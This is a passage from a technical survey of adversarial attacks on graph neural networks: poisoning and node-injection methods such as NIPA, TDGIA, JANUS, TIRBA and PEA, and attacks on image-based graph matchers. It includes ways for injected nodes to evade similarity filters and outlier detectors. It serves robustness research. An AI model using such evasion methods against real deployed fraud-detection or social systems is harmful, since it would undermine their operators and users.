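The change is large when training on the injected accounts moves the weights in the same direction as training on the genuine node. Such accounts are useful training examples, which would explain how the model can perform well before the unlearning request. Unlearning them then damages what the model learned about real users.

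The experiments use a two-layer GCN trained on 90% of the nodes of Cora, Citeseer, Pubmed and the image-sharing network Flickr, and test three published unlearning methods. Deletion without injected nodes barely lowers accuracy, from 85.0% to 84.6% on Cora with one of the methods, while the paper reports significant losses from the crafted requests. The injected nodes equal 5% of all nodes and have up to five edges each, although the paper calls the requests small. On Cora, this means about 135 injected nodes and up to 675 edges, or 13% of the existing edges, well above the usual 5% budget.

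The attack's objective evaluates the unlearned model on a graph that still contains the injected accounts, although an owner who honours the deletion request would presumably remove them from the graph too. The objective also has no term for accuracy before the deletion and relies on the limit on edges to keep the attack hidden. Both details matter when testing for this attack. An owner can avoid the problem by retraining from scratch on the cleaned graph, which leaves no trace of the accounts in the weights, but unlearning was meant to save that computation.

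### A closed-form attack on features

Every attack described so far has to search for the changes it makes. *A Separation Principle for Adversarial Attacks and Defense of Graph Neural Networks* (2026) derives a formula for an optimal attack on features, but leaves edge changes as an open problem. It is relevant here because it shows precisely how node degree affects an attack, and because its main comparison is with Nettack.

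It uses Nettack's linear surrogate with any number of layers $K$ and lets features change by fractions. A feature change $\Delta X$ then moves the class scores by $\hat{A}^K \Delta X W$. The attack, called SepAttack, maximises the size of this movement while the squared changes add up to at most $\gamma$, which here denotes the budget:

$$\max_{\Delta X} \left\|\hat{A}^K \Delta X W\right\|_2^2 \quad \text{subject to} \quad \left\|\Delta X\right\|_F^2 \leq \gamma$$

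The norm of a product is at most the product of the norms. The norm of $\hat{A}^K$ is always 1, so the maximum cannot exceed $\gamma\lambda_1$, where $\lambda_1$ is the largest eigenvalue of $WW^\top$. The following change reaches that bound:

$$\Delta X^\star = \sqrt{\gamma}\; s\, w_1^\top, \qquad s_i = \sqrt{\frac{d_i}{\sum_j d_j}}$$

The vector $s$ depends only on the graph and determines how much to change each node. The vector $w_1$, the eigenvector for $\lambda_1$, depends only on the weights and determines which features to change. The paper's title refers to this separation. In the chain of four papers, the degrees including self-edges are 2, 3, 3 and 2, so each middle paper gets 30% of the squared budget and each end paper gets 20%.

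The formula places more changes on well-connected nodes because their features reach more neighbours. This is consistent with the finding that predictions for poorly connected nodes change first, because the formula maximises how far all the scores in the graph move, not how many predictions change.

For a single target, the expression is still a product, but with different factors. The table shows each attack's average success rate over five runs on 40 targets when it could change only features.

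| | Time per target, Cora | Cora, 1 feature | Cora, 5 features | Citeseer, 1 feature | Citeseer, 5 features |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SepAttack on the target | 5 ms | 13.0% | 23.0% | 8.5% | 19.5% |
| Nettack on the target | 352 ms | 8.0% | 19.5% | 5.5% | 10.5% |
| Integrated gradients on the target | 154 s | 3.5% | 13.0% | 2.0% | 6.0% |
| SepAttack through neighbours | 6 ms | 9.5% | 19.0% | 7.5% | 15.5% |
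| Nettack through neighbours | 407 ms | 6.0% | 16.5% | 5.0% | 10.0% |

SepAttack is much faster, but its higher success rates should be treated with caution. With five features on Cora, the gap between 23.0% and 19.5% is seven attacks out of 200. For a two-layer GCN, Nettack already scores features with the same product as SepAttack's targeted formula, which multiplies the weight with which a node reaches the target by how strongly the feature favors the wrong class. The gap must therefore come from something else, perhaps Nettack's word test or the weights each attack used, and the comparison doesn't isolate the cause. The integrated-gradients attack used only three points along its path, whereas Wu and colleagues had used 20 for accurate scores. None of the attacks in this comparison could change edges, but Nettack succeeded against nearly every target when it could change edges and had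 a budget of degree plus 2.

How well an attack transfers to other architectures depends on the data. When features are continuous, different GNNs trained on the same graph learn nearly the same $w_1$, and on Cora-ML SepAttack did 97% to 102% as much damage to four other architectures as to the GCN it was designed on. It did only 21% to 69% as much on graphs with binary word lists.

### Recognising a weak attack

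In Peng and Xu's results, topology PGD with cross-entropy failed to lower the accuracy of a retrained GCN on Cora. The GCN scored 83.7%, compared with 82.8% under no attack and 81.8% under random flips. A tester who had run only this attack would have concluded that the GCN tolerates changes to 5% of its edges. The attack probably failed because this form of PGD assumes fixed weights, whereas the GCN was retrained after the attack. The choice of loss also contributed, since PGD with a margin loss lowered accuracy to 80.5%.

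Comparing an attack with random flips on the same budget takes the least computation of any check, and we learn nothing about the model from an attack that can't beat them. Published baselines have failed this check. FGSM did worse than random false edges on PolBlogs, and Metattack's first-order version did worse than DICE. If random flips do nearly as much damage as the attack, the budget is too generous, and the result reflects the budget more than the attacker's skill. This might happen for targets that receive more false edges than they have real ones.

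Even a mediocre search can beat random edge flips, so poisoning tests, too, need a second optimiser with the same access and budget for comparison. On Cora, Meta-Self easily beats random flips, reducing accuracy to 75.2%, but MetaDist lowers it by another eight points with the same number of changes. A difference between the two optimisers counts only if it exceeds the variation between training runs, which was 1.2 points for MetaDist on Cora.

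Testers can check whether an attack's search is working by raising its budget beyond realistic levels. With enough false edges, an attacker can surround every node with members of other classes, so a GCN's accuracy should eventually fall below that of a classifier that ignores edges. Zügner and Günnemann reduced a GCN's accuracy on Cora-ML to below 50% in this way. If an ordinary GCN's accuracy levels off well above that of the edge-free classifier, the search has stalled. A model with a defence may level off for a legitimate reason, such as ignoring most edges. The tester can find out by flipping edges by hand around a few nodes and checking whether the predictions change.

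## Attacks that inject new nodes

Nettack and Metattack change edges between existing nodes. Sun, Wang and colleagues (2019) point out in *Node Injection Attacks on Graphs via Reinforcement Learning* that doing this on a social network requires breaking into members' accounts or the database, or persuading specific members to add or drop specific friends. Creating fake accounts is much easier, though on some platforms real users must still accept their connection requests.

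Node injection leaves the original graph intact and adds rows and columns to its matrices:

$$A' = \begin{pmatrix} A & B \\ B^\top & C \end{pmatrix}, \qquad X' = \begin{pmatrix} X \\ X_{\mathrm{new}} \end{pmatrix}$$

$B$ records the edges between old and new nodes, $C$ records the edges among the new nodes, and $X_{\mathrm{new}}$ holds the new nodes' features. The attacker chooses how many nodes to add, which features to give them and where to connect them, so a specification should limit all three.

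A budget stated as a number of nodes can understate how much an attack changes the graph. A graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges has an average degree of $2m/n$, so adding $rn$ nodes of average degree adds $2rm$ edges. For Cora-ML, 5% more nodes means about 140 nodes and 800 edges, which is 10% of the existing edges and twice the usual 5% budget for edge perturbation. Many attacks also give every new node the same number of edges, which could look odd. *GANI* instead samples the new nodes' degrees from the original graph's degrees and picks their neighbours with an evolutionary search.

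### Why limits on features matter

In the averaging example, the node's score is 2/4, and a false edge to an existing −1 node lowers it to 1/5. An attacker who injects a neighbour can also choose its value. With a value of −4, the score becomes

$$\frac{2 - 4}{5} = -0.4$$

and a single new node has changed the prediction. If values must stay between −1 and 1, as they do for genuine nodes, the best the attacker can do is to inject $k$ neighbours of value −1, which gives a score of $(2-k)/(4+k)$. The score turns negative only when $k$ reaches 3, so the attacker now needs as many new nodes as false edges to existing −1 nodes.

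Limiting the range of each feature leaves the attacker much more freedom when nodes have many features. On Cora's word lists, the limit allows any value between 0 and 1, so the attacker could inject a paper that contains all 1,433 words. Against Nettack's linear surrogate, the attacker does best under this limit by switching on every word that favours the wrong class. A cap on the number of active features prevents this, and the insurance specification included one for that reason. Even a capped list may describe a paper that nobody could write. This matters more when features come from text, as in the models targeted by GraphTextack, another injection attack.

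### How NIPA and TDGIA choose edges

NIPA, the attack by Sun and colleagues, poisons the graph before training. It creates a fixed number of new nodes and gives each one the average features of the graph plus random noise. It then uses Q-learning, as RL-S2V does, to decide on edges and class labels. Each move has three steps:

1. Pick one of the new nodes.
2. Pick any other node, new or old, and join the two.
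3. Set the class label of the new node.

With 28 new nodes in Cora-ML, making these three decisions one at a time requires 2,873 scores per move, compared with about 556,000 for scoring every combination. After each move, NIPA retrains a stand-in for the owner's model and receives a reward of 1 if the stand-in's accuracy fell and −1 if it didn't. These frequent rewards avoid a weakness of RL-S2V, which receives only one reward, at the end.

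The table shows the accuracy of a GCN trained on the altered Cora-ML graph. Without an attack it was 85.4%.

| New nodes, as a share of the original nodes | Random edges and labels | NIPA with random labels | NIPA |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 84.0% | 80.4% | 79.0% |
| 2% | 83.6% | 79.5% | 78.4% |
| 5% | 82.0% | 76.3% | 74.6% |
| 10% | 75.6% | 72.1% | 69.8% |

NIPA lets the attacker choose the labels of the injected nodes, which gives the attacker a lot of influence at the larger budgets. The training set contains 10% of the genuine papers, about 281, so at the largest budget the attacker supplies as many labelled papers as the owner does. This probably explains why even random injection lowers accuracy by nearly ten points. Attackers may not control labels in practice. An insurer, for example, is unlikely to let a claimant decide whether the claim is labelled fraudulent in the training data.

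Sun and colleagues also tried to keep the altered graph similar to the original. Even at the largest budget, the exponent of the power law fitted to the node degrees fell only from 1.89 to 1.84. The injected nodes' features are less convincing because they contain noise with a standard deviation of 1. In a dataset such as Citeseer, where each entry is 0 or 1, this noise produces word lists unlike those of any real paper.

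*TDGIA* (2021) is an evasion attack that chooses edges before features. It first scores how easily each existing node's prediction could change and connects new nodes to the ones with the highest scores. It then optimises the new nodes' features by gradient steps. A later variant, ATDGIA, scores a node $u$ that the model still classifies correctly by

$$s_u = (1 - p_u)\left(\frac{0.9}{\sqrt{b\,d_u}} + \frac{0.1}{d_u}\right)$$

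where $p_u$ is the model's probability for the node's class, $d_u$ is the node's degree and $b$ is the number of edges per new node. Apart from the factor 0.9, the first term in the bracket is the weight that a GCN gives to an edge between the two nodes. With $b = 20$, the bracket is 0.19 for a node with two edges and 0.05 for one with 20, so the attack favours poorly connected nodes about whose class the model is unsure.

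### Injection and homophily

*Understanding and Improving Graph Injection Attack by Promoting Unnoticeability*, by Chen, Yang and colleagues, introduces ATDGIA and explains why injection is powerful and why simple defences can stop it. For a linear GNN with fixed weights, they prove that the best injection attack does at least as much harm as the best attack that changes existing edges and features, with an equal or smaller budget. They prove this by converting edge changes into node injections. For each false edge between nodes $u$ and $v$, the attacker injects a node connected to both and sets its features so that $u$'s prediction changes exactly as it would have with the false edge. The attacker can then adjust those features to do more harm.

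In the theorem, one injected node counts the same as one changed edge, which favours injection because the new node in this construction comes with two edges and a complete set of features. The result therefore doesn't show that injection is stronger when both attackers add the same number of edges.

Chen, Yang and colleagues prove that, in this construction, a gradient step on the new node's features never makes the node more similar to its target and usually makes it less similar. This reduces homophily and makes the false edges easy to find, because a defender can measure the cosine similarity between the features at the two ends of each edge and drop the edges that score too low. GNNGuard, an earlier defence, worked in much the same way.

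A second theorem states that, with such a filter in place, injecting nodes does no more harm than adding edges. The filter in the proof removes every edge whose similarity is no higher than the lowest similarity in the clean graph. The proof assumes that a node's features reveal its class exactly, which makes false edges unusually easy to recognise. Real features are noisier, and 19% of Cora's edges join papers of different classes, so a practical filter has to remove some genuine edges or keep some false ones.

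The experiments support the general claim. On Cora, five injection attacks reduced accuracy, averaged over all the models tested, from 84.7% to between 60% and 67%. The best of the models that filter edges by similarity kept at least 83% accuracy under each attack.

Chen, Yang and colleagues then added homophily to the attacker's objective. Using the similarity $h_u$ between a node's features and its neighbours' weighted features, the attacker now maximises

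$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{atk}} + \frac{\lambda}{|V_{\mathrm{new}}|}\sum_{u \in V_{\mathrm{new}}} h_u$$

where $V_{\mathrm{new}}$ is the set of new nodes and $\lambda$ sets the price of looking out of place. They call this the harmonious adversarial objective (HAO). It is a penalty rather than a hard limit, because an attacker who first optimised without regard to homophily and then deleted every suspicious edge could end up with no edges at all.

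An attacker can often satisfy a similarity constraint because similarity depends on every feature, while the model may rely on only a few. Suppose nodes have ten features between −1 and 1, the target has a value of 1 for all of them, and the model uses only the first. A new node with −1 for the first feature and 1 for the rest does as much damage as one with −1 for all ten, but its cosine similarity to the target is 0.8 instead of −1. Trained networks spread their weights over many features, so an attacker usually has to give up more similarity to do the same damage.

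The table shows the accuracy on Cora of the best model in each group, with and without HAO. The strongest defences add measures such as layer normalisation, which rescales representations, and FLAG, which trains the model on adversarially altered features. In this comparison, PGD connects new nodes at random and optimises only their features, while AGIA uses gradients for both edges and features.

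| Attack | Similarity filters, no HAO | Similarity filters, HAO | Strongest defences, no HAO | Strongest defences, HAO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.1% | 52.6% | 85.7% | 78.0% |
| AGIA | 83.4% | 47.2% | 85.8% | 75.3% |
| TDGIA | 83.4% | 57.0% | 85.7% | 79.5% |
| ATDGIA | 83.1% | 42.2% | 85.4% | 76.9% |

Under HAO, the filters are less accurate than a network that ignores edges, which scores 61.8%. Testing with only the original attacks would have made these filters look almost unbreakable. The strongest defences lose much less, about 8 to 12 points from their clean accuracy of 87.3%. Averaged over all models, HAO lowers accuracy on Cora by only 1.6 to 6.3 points, because getting past filters makes it somewhat less harmful to undefended GNNs.

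### One new node and one edge

Several attacks inject only one node. *Single Node Injection Attack against Graph Neural Networks* (2021) introduced G-NIA, which trains a generator instead of optimising a new node for every target. The generator produces the node's features and then its edges. During training, the attack feeds the resulting graph to a surrogate GNN and uses the loss to improve the generator. Once trained, G-NIA can attack a new target in a single pass.

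Zhang, Pei and colleagues (2025), in *JANUS*, replace the surrogate with queries. Their attacker doesn't have the victim's weights but can see how its loss on a target changes, which in practice requires access to class probabilities. The attack has four steps:

1. A GNN summarises the target's neighbourhood.
2. A generator combines the summary with a short code and random noise to produce the new node's features.
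3. Another network scores the possible neighbours and draws one to connect.
4. The attack queries the victim and earns a reward if the loss rises, with a bonus if the victim misclassifies the target.

Two penalties push the generator towards ordinary-looking nodes. One compares the new node's features $x$ with those of well-connected genuine nodes near the target, $x_1, \dots, x_n$:

$$\min_{\gamma} \sum_j \gamma_j \left\|x - x_j\right\|^2, \qquad \gamma_j \geq 0, \quad \sum_j \gamma_j = 1$$

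As written, the minimum puts all the weight on the closest $x_j$, so the new node only needs to resemble one of these genuine nodes, although Zhang and colleagues describe this as aligning the new features with a whole distribution. The other penalty comes from a discriminator, a network that learns to tell altered graphs from genuine ones. The discriminator is also trained to recover the short code from the altered graph, which encourages the generator to use the code to control the structure.

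The main experiment attacks a two-layer GCN on eight datasets, adding one node and one edge per target. The GCN misclassified 41% to 67% of the targets on the four datasets with discrete features, including Cora and Citeseer, and 79% to 99% on the four with continuous features. Under TDGIA, the rates were 31% to 44% on the discrete datasets and 69% to 95% on the continuous ones. This gap is consistent with the attacker gaining most from choosing feature values freely, though the datasets also differ in other ways.

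The penalties also made the attack more successful. On Citeseer, the misclassification rate was 66.9% with both penalties and 43.2% with neither. Zhang and colleagues conclude that stealth helps an attack succeed. But a penalty can't raise the highest success rate an attacker could reach, so the attack without penalties must have ended far below that rate. More likely, the penalties helped by steering a difficult search towards realistic nodes.

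*Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (Lan and Yuan, 2026) presents TIRBA, which also relies on queries that return prediction scores. It first finds the class with the victim model's second-highest score for the target, assuming that the boundary with this class is the easiest to cross. It uses the average features of accessible nodes in that class to guide the new node's features. Then it connects the new node to the target and queries the victim again. The reward is the increase in cross-entropy relative to the victim's original prediction, so the attacker doesn't need the true label.

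TIRBA is named for coordinating features and edges, but its main experiments barely test this coordination. The edge to the target is mandatory, and the network that chooses edges operates only when the budget allows more than one edge. The experiments cover four citation networks and four victim models: GCN, GAT, SGC (a linear GCN) and APPNP, which spreads predictions over longer distances.

The table shows the share of targets that a GCN misclassified after the attacker injected one node with one edge. G2A2C is an earlier attack that also learns from queries, and both papers include it.

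| | No attack (JANUS paper) | G2A2C | JANUS | No attack (TIRBA paper) | Random node | G2A2C | TIRBA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora | 19.1% | 39.1% | 60.7% | 19.8% | 23.7% | 33.1% | 63.8% |
| Citeseer | 25.1% | 50.3% | 66.9% | 31.6% | 37.0% | 53.7% | 74.0% |
| Cora-ML | 14.4% | 72.6% | 79.3% | 21.5% | 22.8% | 35.2% | 58.9% |
| Pubmed | 21.9% | 73.4% | 89.5% | 23.7% | 62.8% | 81.2% | 88.8% |

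These figures can't show whether JANUS or TIRBA is stronger, because G2A2C's rate on Cora-ML is 72.6% in one paper and 35.2% in the other, under nominally the same budget. Zhang and colleagues treat Cora-ML's features as continuous. If Lan and Yuan treat them differently, that could explain much of the gap.

On Pubmed, the random baseline raised the error rate by 39 points with one node, so about 60% of TIRBA's effect there required no learning. On Cora, the random node added only four points and TIRBA added 44, which is much better evidence that TIRBA's search is good. The GAT was the most resistant victim model on Cora, Citeseer and Cora-ML, with error rates of 51.1%, 64.1% and 47.0%, but the least resistant on Pubmed, with 94.0%.

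TIRBA's features need the same checks as NIPA's. They come from a sigmoid function, which outputs fractions, and the attack can exceed the limit on active features because it is imposed only through a penalty. When node features are word lists, a tester should round the generated features, enforce the limit and measure the success rate again.

### Blank nodes with fractional edges

Kohli and Sikdar (2026), in *PEANUT*, need only one query and no training. Their attack, PEA, requires the victim's output scores for every node in the graph. It also requires a model that accepts edges with any weight, since PEA attaches new nodes by many weak edges:

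1. Query the victim once and put its output scores in a matrix $Z$, with one row per node.
2. Find $u$, the eigenvector of $ZZ^\top$ with the largest eigenvalue, and choose its sign so that most entries are positive.
3. Connect each new node to every old node $i$ with a weight proportional to $u_i$, replacing negative weights with zero.
4. Give the new nodes features of zero.

A blank node can do harm because it relays messages. In the first round of message passing, it collects a weighted sum of the features of all the nodes it touches. In the second, it sends that sum back to them. For a two-layer linear GCN without self-edges, whose weights turn node $j$'s features into scores $h_j$, the change in node $i$'s scores is

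$$\Delta z_i = \Delta^2\, u_i \sum_j u_j h_j$$

if the attacker can add entries directly to the normalised adjacency matrix and keeps all the weights, where $\Delta^2$ is the budget. All the nodes with positive $u_i$ receive the same vector, scaled by $u_i$, so a large enough attack pushes them towards the same class. Kohli and Sikdar show that the most damaging $u$ comes from the matrix of the $h_j$. An outsider can't see these, so PEA substitutes the outputs $Z$.

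Node injection is extremely damaging when a deployed system exposes its normalised adjacency matrix. On Cora, two new nodes reduced the linear GCN's accuracy from 86.9% to 27.7%, and larger budgets had the same result. The F1 score, averaged over the seven classes, fell to 6.2%. A model that assigned every test paper to one class containing 27.7% of them would get the same accuracy and F1 score.

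More often, the attacker can change only the ordinary adjacency matrix. The table shows how many percentage points of accuracy the linear GCN lost when the new nodes amounted to 5% of the original ones.

| | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed |
|---|---|---|---|
| PEA | 41.6 | 8.9 | 35.5 |
| Random fractional edges | 33.3 | 6.4 | 29.4 |
| ATDGIA | 28.3 | 10.3 | 11.4 |
| TDGIA | 16.0 | 9.6 | 5.5 |
| G2A2C | 9.8 | 5.2 | 20.1 |

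Random fractional edges beat every rival on Cora and Pubmed, which suggests that the permitted changes matter more than PEA's choice of eigenvector. For 135 new nodes on Cora, the budget limits the sum of the squared edge weights to 625, which allows 625 edges of weight 1. Spread evenly over all 365,580 possible connections between new and old nodes, the same budget allows a weight of 0.041 on each, or about 15,100 in total. This is nearly three times the total weight of Cora's 5,278 original edges. With 1% new nodes, PEA lowered the model's score on Cora by only 0.7 points, compared with 2.2 for both ATDGIA and G2A2C.

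A system that accepts only whole edges can block the fractional-edge version of PEA by checking its input. Kohli and Sikdar also describe a whole-edge version but leave improving it to future work. Fractional edges are more natural in road networks because traffic models often weight edges by distance. On PEMS-BAY, a road network dataset, the largest attack raised the average forecasting error from 1.79 to 2.62. A simple rule based on node degrees raised it to 2.91.

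PEA also increased prediction errors for molecules. On ESOL, a water solubility dataset whose molecules average only 13 atoms, adding five nodes raised the error from 0.42 to 0.86, and random weights raised it to 0.77. Molecules with five blank atoms and fractional bonds don't exist, so the result shows a weakness in the software rather than a way to disguise a real compound.

The damage from injected nodes depends heavily on how a model combines messages. With 5% new nodes on Cora, all with zero features, GIN, which sums messages from neighbouring nodes, lost about 50 points, while GraphSAGE, which averages them, lost 3.1. Switching GIN to averaging reduced its loss to 4.7 points. But GraphSAGE lost 54.5 points when the new nodes had random features, so testing only with zero-feature nodes would have greatly overstated its robustness.

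### Whether the newer attacks get past filters

Kohli and Sikdar's own test of defences supports the claim that injection damages homophily. They gave the new nodes features copied from genuine papers and applied a Jaccard filter, which removes edges between papers that share too few words. With 5% new nodes on Cora, PEA lowered the linear GCN's accuracy by 45.7 points without the filter and by 0.4 points with it. The filter works despite the copied features because the new nodes connect to papers on every subject.

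However, the strict filter threshold in this result reduced accuracy on the clean graph from 86.9% to 83.5%. A looser threshold reduced clean accuracy by less than a point, but PEA with 10% new nodes then lowered accuracy by 37.8 points. A defence that simplifies the adjacency matrix by singular value decomposition (SVD), without using features, gave little protection even against the 5% attack, which still lowered accuracy by 35.3 points.

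JANUS does better against a similarity filter. The table shows the share of targets that each defended model misclassified.

| Attack | Citeseer, GNNGuard | Citeseer, FLAG | OGB-Products, GNNGuard | OGB-Products, FLAG |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDGIA | 45.8% | 43.7% | 80.5% | 75.7% |
| TDGIA with HAO | 49.6% | 47.9% | 90.9% | 87.3% |
| JANUS | 60.4% | 50.5% | 93.2% | 98.1% |

HAO strengthened TDGIA in every column, as Chen, Yang and colleagues would predict, and JANUS had a larger effect. But these attacks were very large; on Citeseer, they added 1,000 nodes with two edges each to a graph of 3,327 nodes and 4,732 edges. The comparison also omits the defended models' error rates both without an attack and under random injection, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage came from the number of new nodes.

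A node that gets past a similarity filter can still look unusual in other ways. Zhang and colleagues ran an isolation forest, a general-purpose outlier detector, on the node features of a sample of OGB-Products, a network of products that people buy together. Its AUC, the probability that it ranks a random injected node as more suspicious than a random genuine one, was 0.90 for TDGIA with HAO and 0.48, about chance, for JANUS. HAO requires a new node to resemble its neighbours, but the node can still have a combination of features that no genuine node has.

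The JANUS result is encouraging for an attacker, but it covers only one detector, an isolation forest that had no examples of injected nodes to learn from. JANUS trained against its own discriminator, and a detector trained on JANUS's output might find patterns that the isolation forest misses.

Lan and Yuan didn't test TIRBA against any defence. Its design suggests that a filter could be effective, because TIRBA pulls the new node's features towards those of another class and then connects the node directly to the target. With a budget of one edge, the new node's homophily is its similarity to the target, and removing that edge undoes the attack. Adding HAO's penalty to TIRBA's reward would show how much of the attack's success rate depends on the mismatch between the two nodes' features.

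## Attacks on matchers whose graphs come from images or program code

The attacks described so far change a graph directly. A matcher for images or programs builds its graphs from them, so an attacker changes the graph by changing an image or program. The attacker usually can't choose a single edge to flip, but one small change to the image or program may alter many features and several edges at once.

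### How a photograph becomes a graph

The keypoint matcher by Rolínek and colleagues follows a typical sequence:

1. VGG16, an image network trained on ordinary photographs, computes features across the whole picture. The matcher reads the features at each keypoint, interpolating between grid positions.
2. A Delaunay triangulation joins the keypoints into triangles, whose sides become the edges.
3. A GNN combines each keypoint's features with those of its neighbours, using their relative positions. Each edge then gets the difference between the features of its two endpoints.
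4. The matcher computes a similarity for every possible pair of nodes and every possible pair of edges across the two graphs.
5. A solver finds the assignment that fits these similarities best.

Changing pixel values alters the features in step 1 and everything computed from them. Moving a keypoint makes the matcher read features from a different spot, changes the relative positions in step 3, and may change which edges exist.

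Delaunay triangulation connects points into triangles so that no point lies inside the circle through any triangle's corners. For keypoints at pixel coordinates (0, 0), (100, 0), (0, 100) and (103, 103), the circle through the first three has its centre at (50, 50) and a radius of 70.7 pixels. The fourth keypoint is 75.0 pixels from the centre, outside the circle, so the diagonal edge joins the second and third keypoints. If the fourth moves to (97, 97), it is 66.5 pixels from the centre, inside the circle, and the diagonal joins the first and fourth keypoints instead. This shift of six pixels in each direction replaces one of the graph's five edges and changes the degree of every node. If the fourth keypoint had started just outside the circle, a shift of a fraction of a pixel would have been enough.

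Switching a single edge matters because these graphs are small. *Stochastic Iterative Graph Matching* (2021) reports 1 to 12 keypoints and 1 to 27 edges per graph on Pascal VOC, the usual test set. Even in the largest graph, replacing one edge changes nearly 4% of the edges. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2021) criticise matchers for depending on hand-chosen rules such as triangulation or nearest neighbours, which can build unreliable structure into a graph before any attack. A rule that joined every pair of keypoints would leave no edges to switch, although the edges' lengths and directions could still change.

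Abrupt switches in the triangulation also make the attacker's search harder. The triangulation stays the same between switches, so the gradient with respect to a keypoint's position gives no information about a switch one pixel away. The solver's zero gradients, which made this matcher difficult to train, cause a similar problem, and a tester could mistake them for robustness. Rolínek and colleagues' substitute gradient, designed for training, would be a better starting point for an attack.

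### Pixel and keypoint attacks on NGMv2

Ren, Bao and colleagues (2022), in *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching*, tested three attacks on NGMv2, a matcher that uses GNNs to compute node and edge similarities and combines them. The pixel attack may change each colour value by up to 8/255 of its range. The locality attack may move each keypoint by up to 8 pixels along each axis of a 256 × 256 image, which also changes the graph's edges. Both limits are about 3% of the full range. The combined attack may make both changes.

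The experiments use Pascal VOC photographs with hand-marked keypoints. *Deep Graph Matching under Quadratic Constraint* (2021) describes 7,020 training images and 1,682 test images in 20 classes, such as dogs, trains and sofas. Experimenters crop each object and rescale it to 256 × 256 pixels. Accuracy is the share of keypoints that the matcher pairs correctly.

NGMv2's accuracy was 80.4% without an attack. A single FGSM step lowered it to 37.0% by perturbing only the pixels, 64.5% by perturbing only the keypoints, and 33.5% by perturbing both. Adding the keypoint attack to the pixel attack therefore lowered accuracy by only another 3.5 points.

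The supplement to *Appearance and Structure Aware Robust Deep Visual Graph Matching* (2022) also measures which of the matcher's two sets of similarities is more fragile. The experiment computes one set from the attacked input and the other from the clean input, then runs the rest of the matcher. A real attacker could not mix the inputs this way, but the test helps locate the weakness.

| Similarities computed from the attacked input | Pixel attack | Locality attack | Combined attack |
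|---|---|---|---|
| Nodes only | 56.1% | 70.9% | 55.4% |
| Edges only | 40.4% | 69.5% | 37.4% |
| Both | 37.0% | 64.5% | 33.5% |

Under the pixel attack, altering the edge similarities alone did nearly as much harm as altering everything. Ren and colleagues suggest that errors in these similarities have a greater effect on the GNN, which the matcher uses throughout its pipeline.

The way matchers compute edge features may also contribute. If NGMv2 takes differences between endpoints, as Rolínek and colleagues' matcher does, small errors at the two endpoints can combine. Suppose a feature has the value 5 at one end of an edge and 4 at the other, so the edge's value is 1. An attack that moves both endpoints to 4.5 changes the nodes by only 10% and 12.5% but reduces the edge's value to 0.

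Under the locality attack, the gap between nodes and edges was only 1.4 points, although edges might be expected to be much more fragile there because the attack can rewire the graph. These results probably understate the harm that rewiring can do, since a one-step gradient attack cannot target edge switches.

### The ASAR-GM defence

Ren and colleagues' defence, ASAR-GM, combines adversarial training with an extra loss term. In adversarial training, the matcher learns from attacked examples as well as clean ones. ASAR-GM's attacked examples include moved keypoints, whereas the standard version, here called pixel training, changes only pixel values. The extra loss term applies to keypoints that look alike in the two images and are easy to confuse, such as a dog's left and right ears.

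Two of the three versions of ASAR-GM create their training examples with one FGSM step, and the third uses two PGD steps. The one-step versions add only one gradient computation per batch, so they take much less computation than adversarial training with many PGD steps. One of them reached 81.1% accuracy on clean images and 67.4% under the one-step combined attack, about twice NGMv2's score. Its edge similarities remained more vulnerable than its node similarities, with accuracy falling to 69.6% when only the edges were attacked and to 75.5% when only the nodes were.

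The next table gives results under stronger attacks. C&W, named after Carlini and Wagner, is another gradient attack that pushes the model towards a chosen wrong answer. In the transfer attack, the attacker computes the changes on the undefended NGMv2 and applies them to the defended matchers.

| Attack | NGMv2 | NGMv2 with pixel training | ASAR-GM |
|---|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | 24.4% | 70.5% | 70.6% |
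| PGD, 50 steps | 23.9% | 70.5% | 70.6% |
| C&W, 20 steps | 2.3% | 70.7% | 70.8% |
| Combined, 50 steps | 21.5% | 54.1% | 69.6% |
| Transfer | not applicable | 71.3% | 73.2% |

ASAR-GM was no better than pixel training against attacks on pixels, but it was 15.5 points better when the attacker could also move keypoints. Some of that advantage presumably comes from training on moved keypoints. ASAR-GM scored higher under 50 attack steps (69.6%) than under one (67.4%), so the two figures almost certainly come from different versions of it and don't show that extra steps weaken the attack.

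Ren and colleagues treat the flat results between 20 and 50 steps, and the weakness of the transfer attack, as evidence that ASAR-GM is robust and doesn't just obscure the gradients that attacks need. This evidence is encouraging but limited, because accuracy can also level off when an attack is stuck. On the undefended NGMv2, PGD levelled off at about 24%, while C&W reached 2.3% in fewer steps. The combined attack used only PGD, so adding C&W's loss would have made it a harder test. The transfer attack is weak because it relies on an undefended surrogate, which is a poor guide to a defended matcher. In addition, none of these gradient attacks can be directed at edge switches. An attacker could instead sample keypoint positions at random, recompute the triangulation each time and keep the most harmful result. As with any attack, the resulting accuracy of 69.6% is an upper limit on worst-case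 accuracy. A certificate would give a lower limit.

The defence was less effective on PCA-GM, an earlier matcher. The attacks in this table used 20 PGD steps.

| PCA-GM's training | No attack | Pixel | Locality | Combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 64.8% | 14.0% | 31.5% | 12.6% |
| On pixel attacks | 54.5% | 54.2% | 36.7% | 36.5% |
| On locality attacks | 66.2% | 46.2% | 51.1% | 38.1% |
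| With the extra loss term | 60.9% | 56.8% | 46.1% | 44.2% |

Pixel training almost removed the effect of the pixel attack but lowered clean accuracy by ten points. The matcher may have learned to rely less on appearance and more on the layout of the keypoints, which would explain why it remained vulnerable when the keypoints moved. The table also shows that 20 steps of the locality attack can halve a matcher's accuracy, a much larger drop than the one-step attack caused on NGMv2.

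Training on locality attacks raised PCA-GM's clean accuracy by 1.4 points, and Ren and colleagues recommend it for improving matchers even where nobody expects an attack. Random keypoint noise did not raise NGMv2's clean accuracy, which stayed at 80.4% when they recomputed the edges after moving the keypoints and fell to 70.9% when they kept the old edges.

Averages do not show that an attack can make a matcher fail completely on some image pairs. In one randomly chosen pair of photographs of people, NGMv2 matched 12 of 14 keypoints correctly before the attack and one afterwards, while the defended matcher got four right. In a pair of horse photographs, the combined attack reduced the undefended matcher's correct keypoints from eight out of ten to none, while the defended matcher kept all eight.

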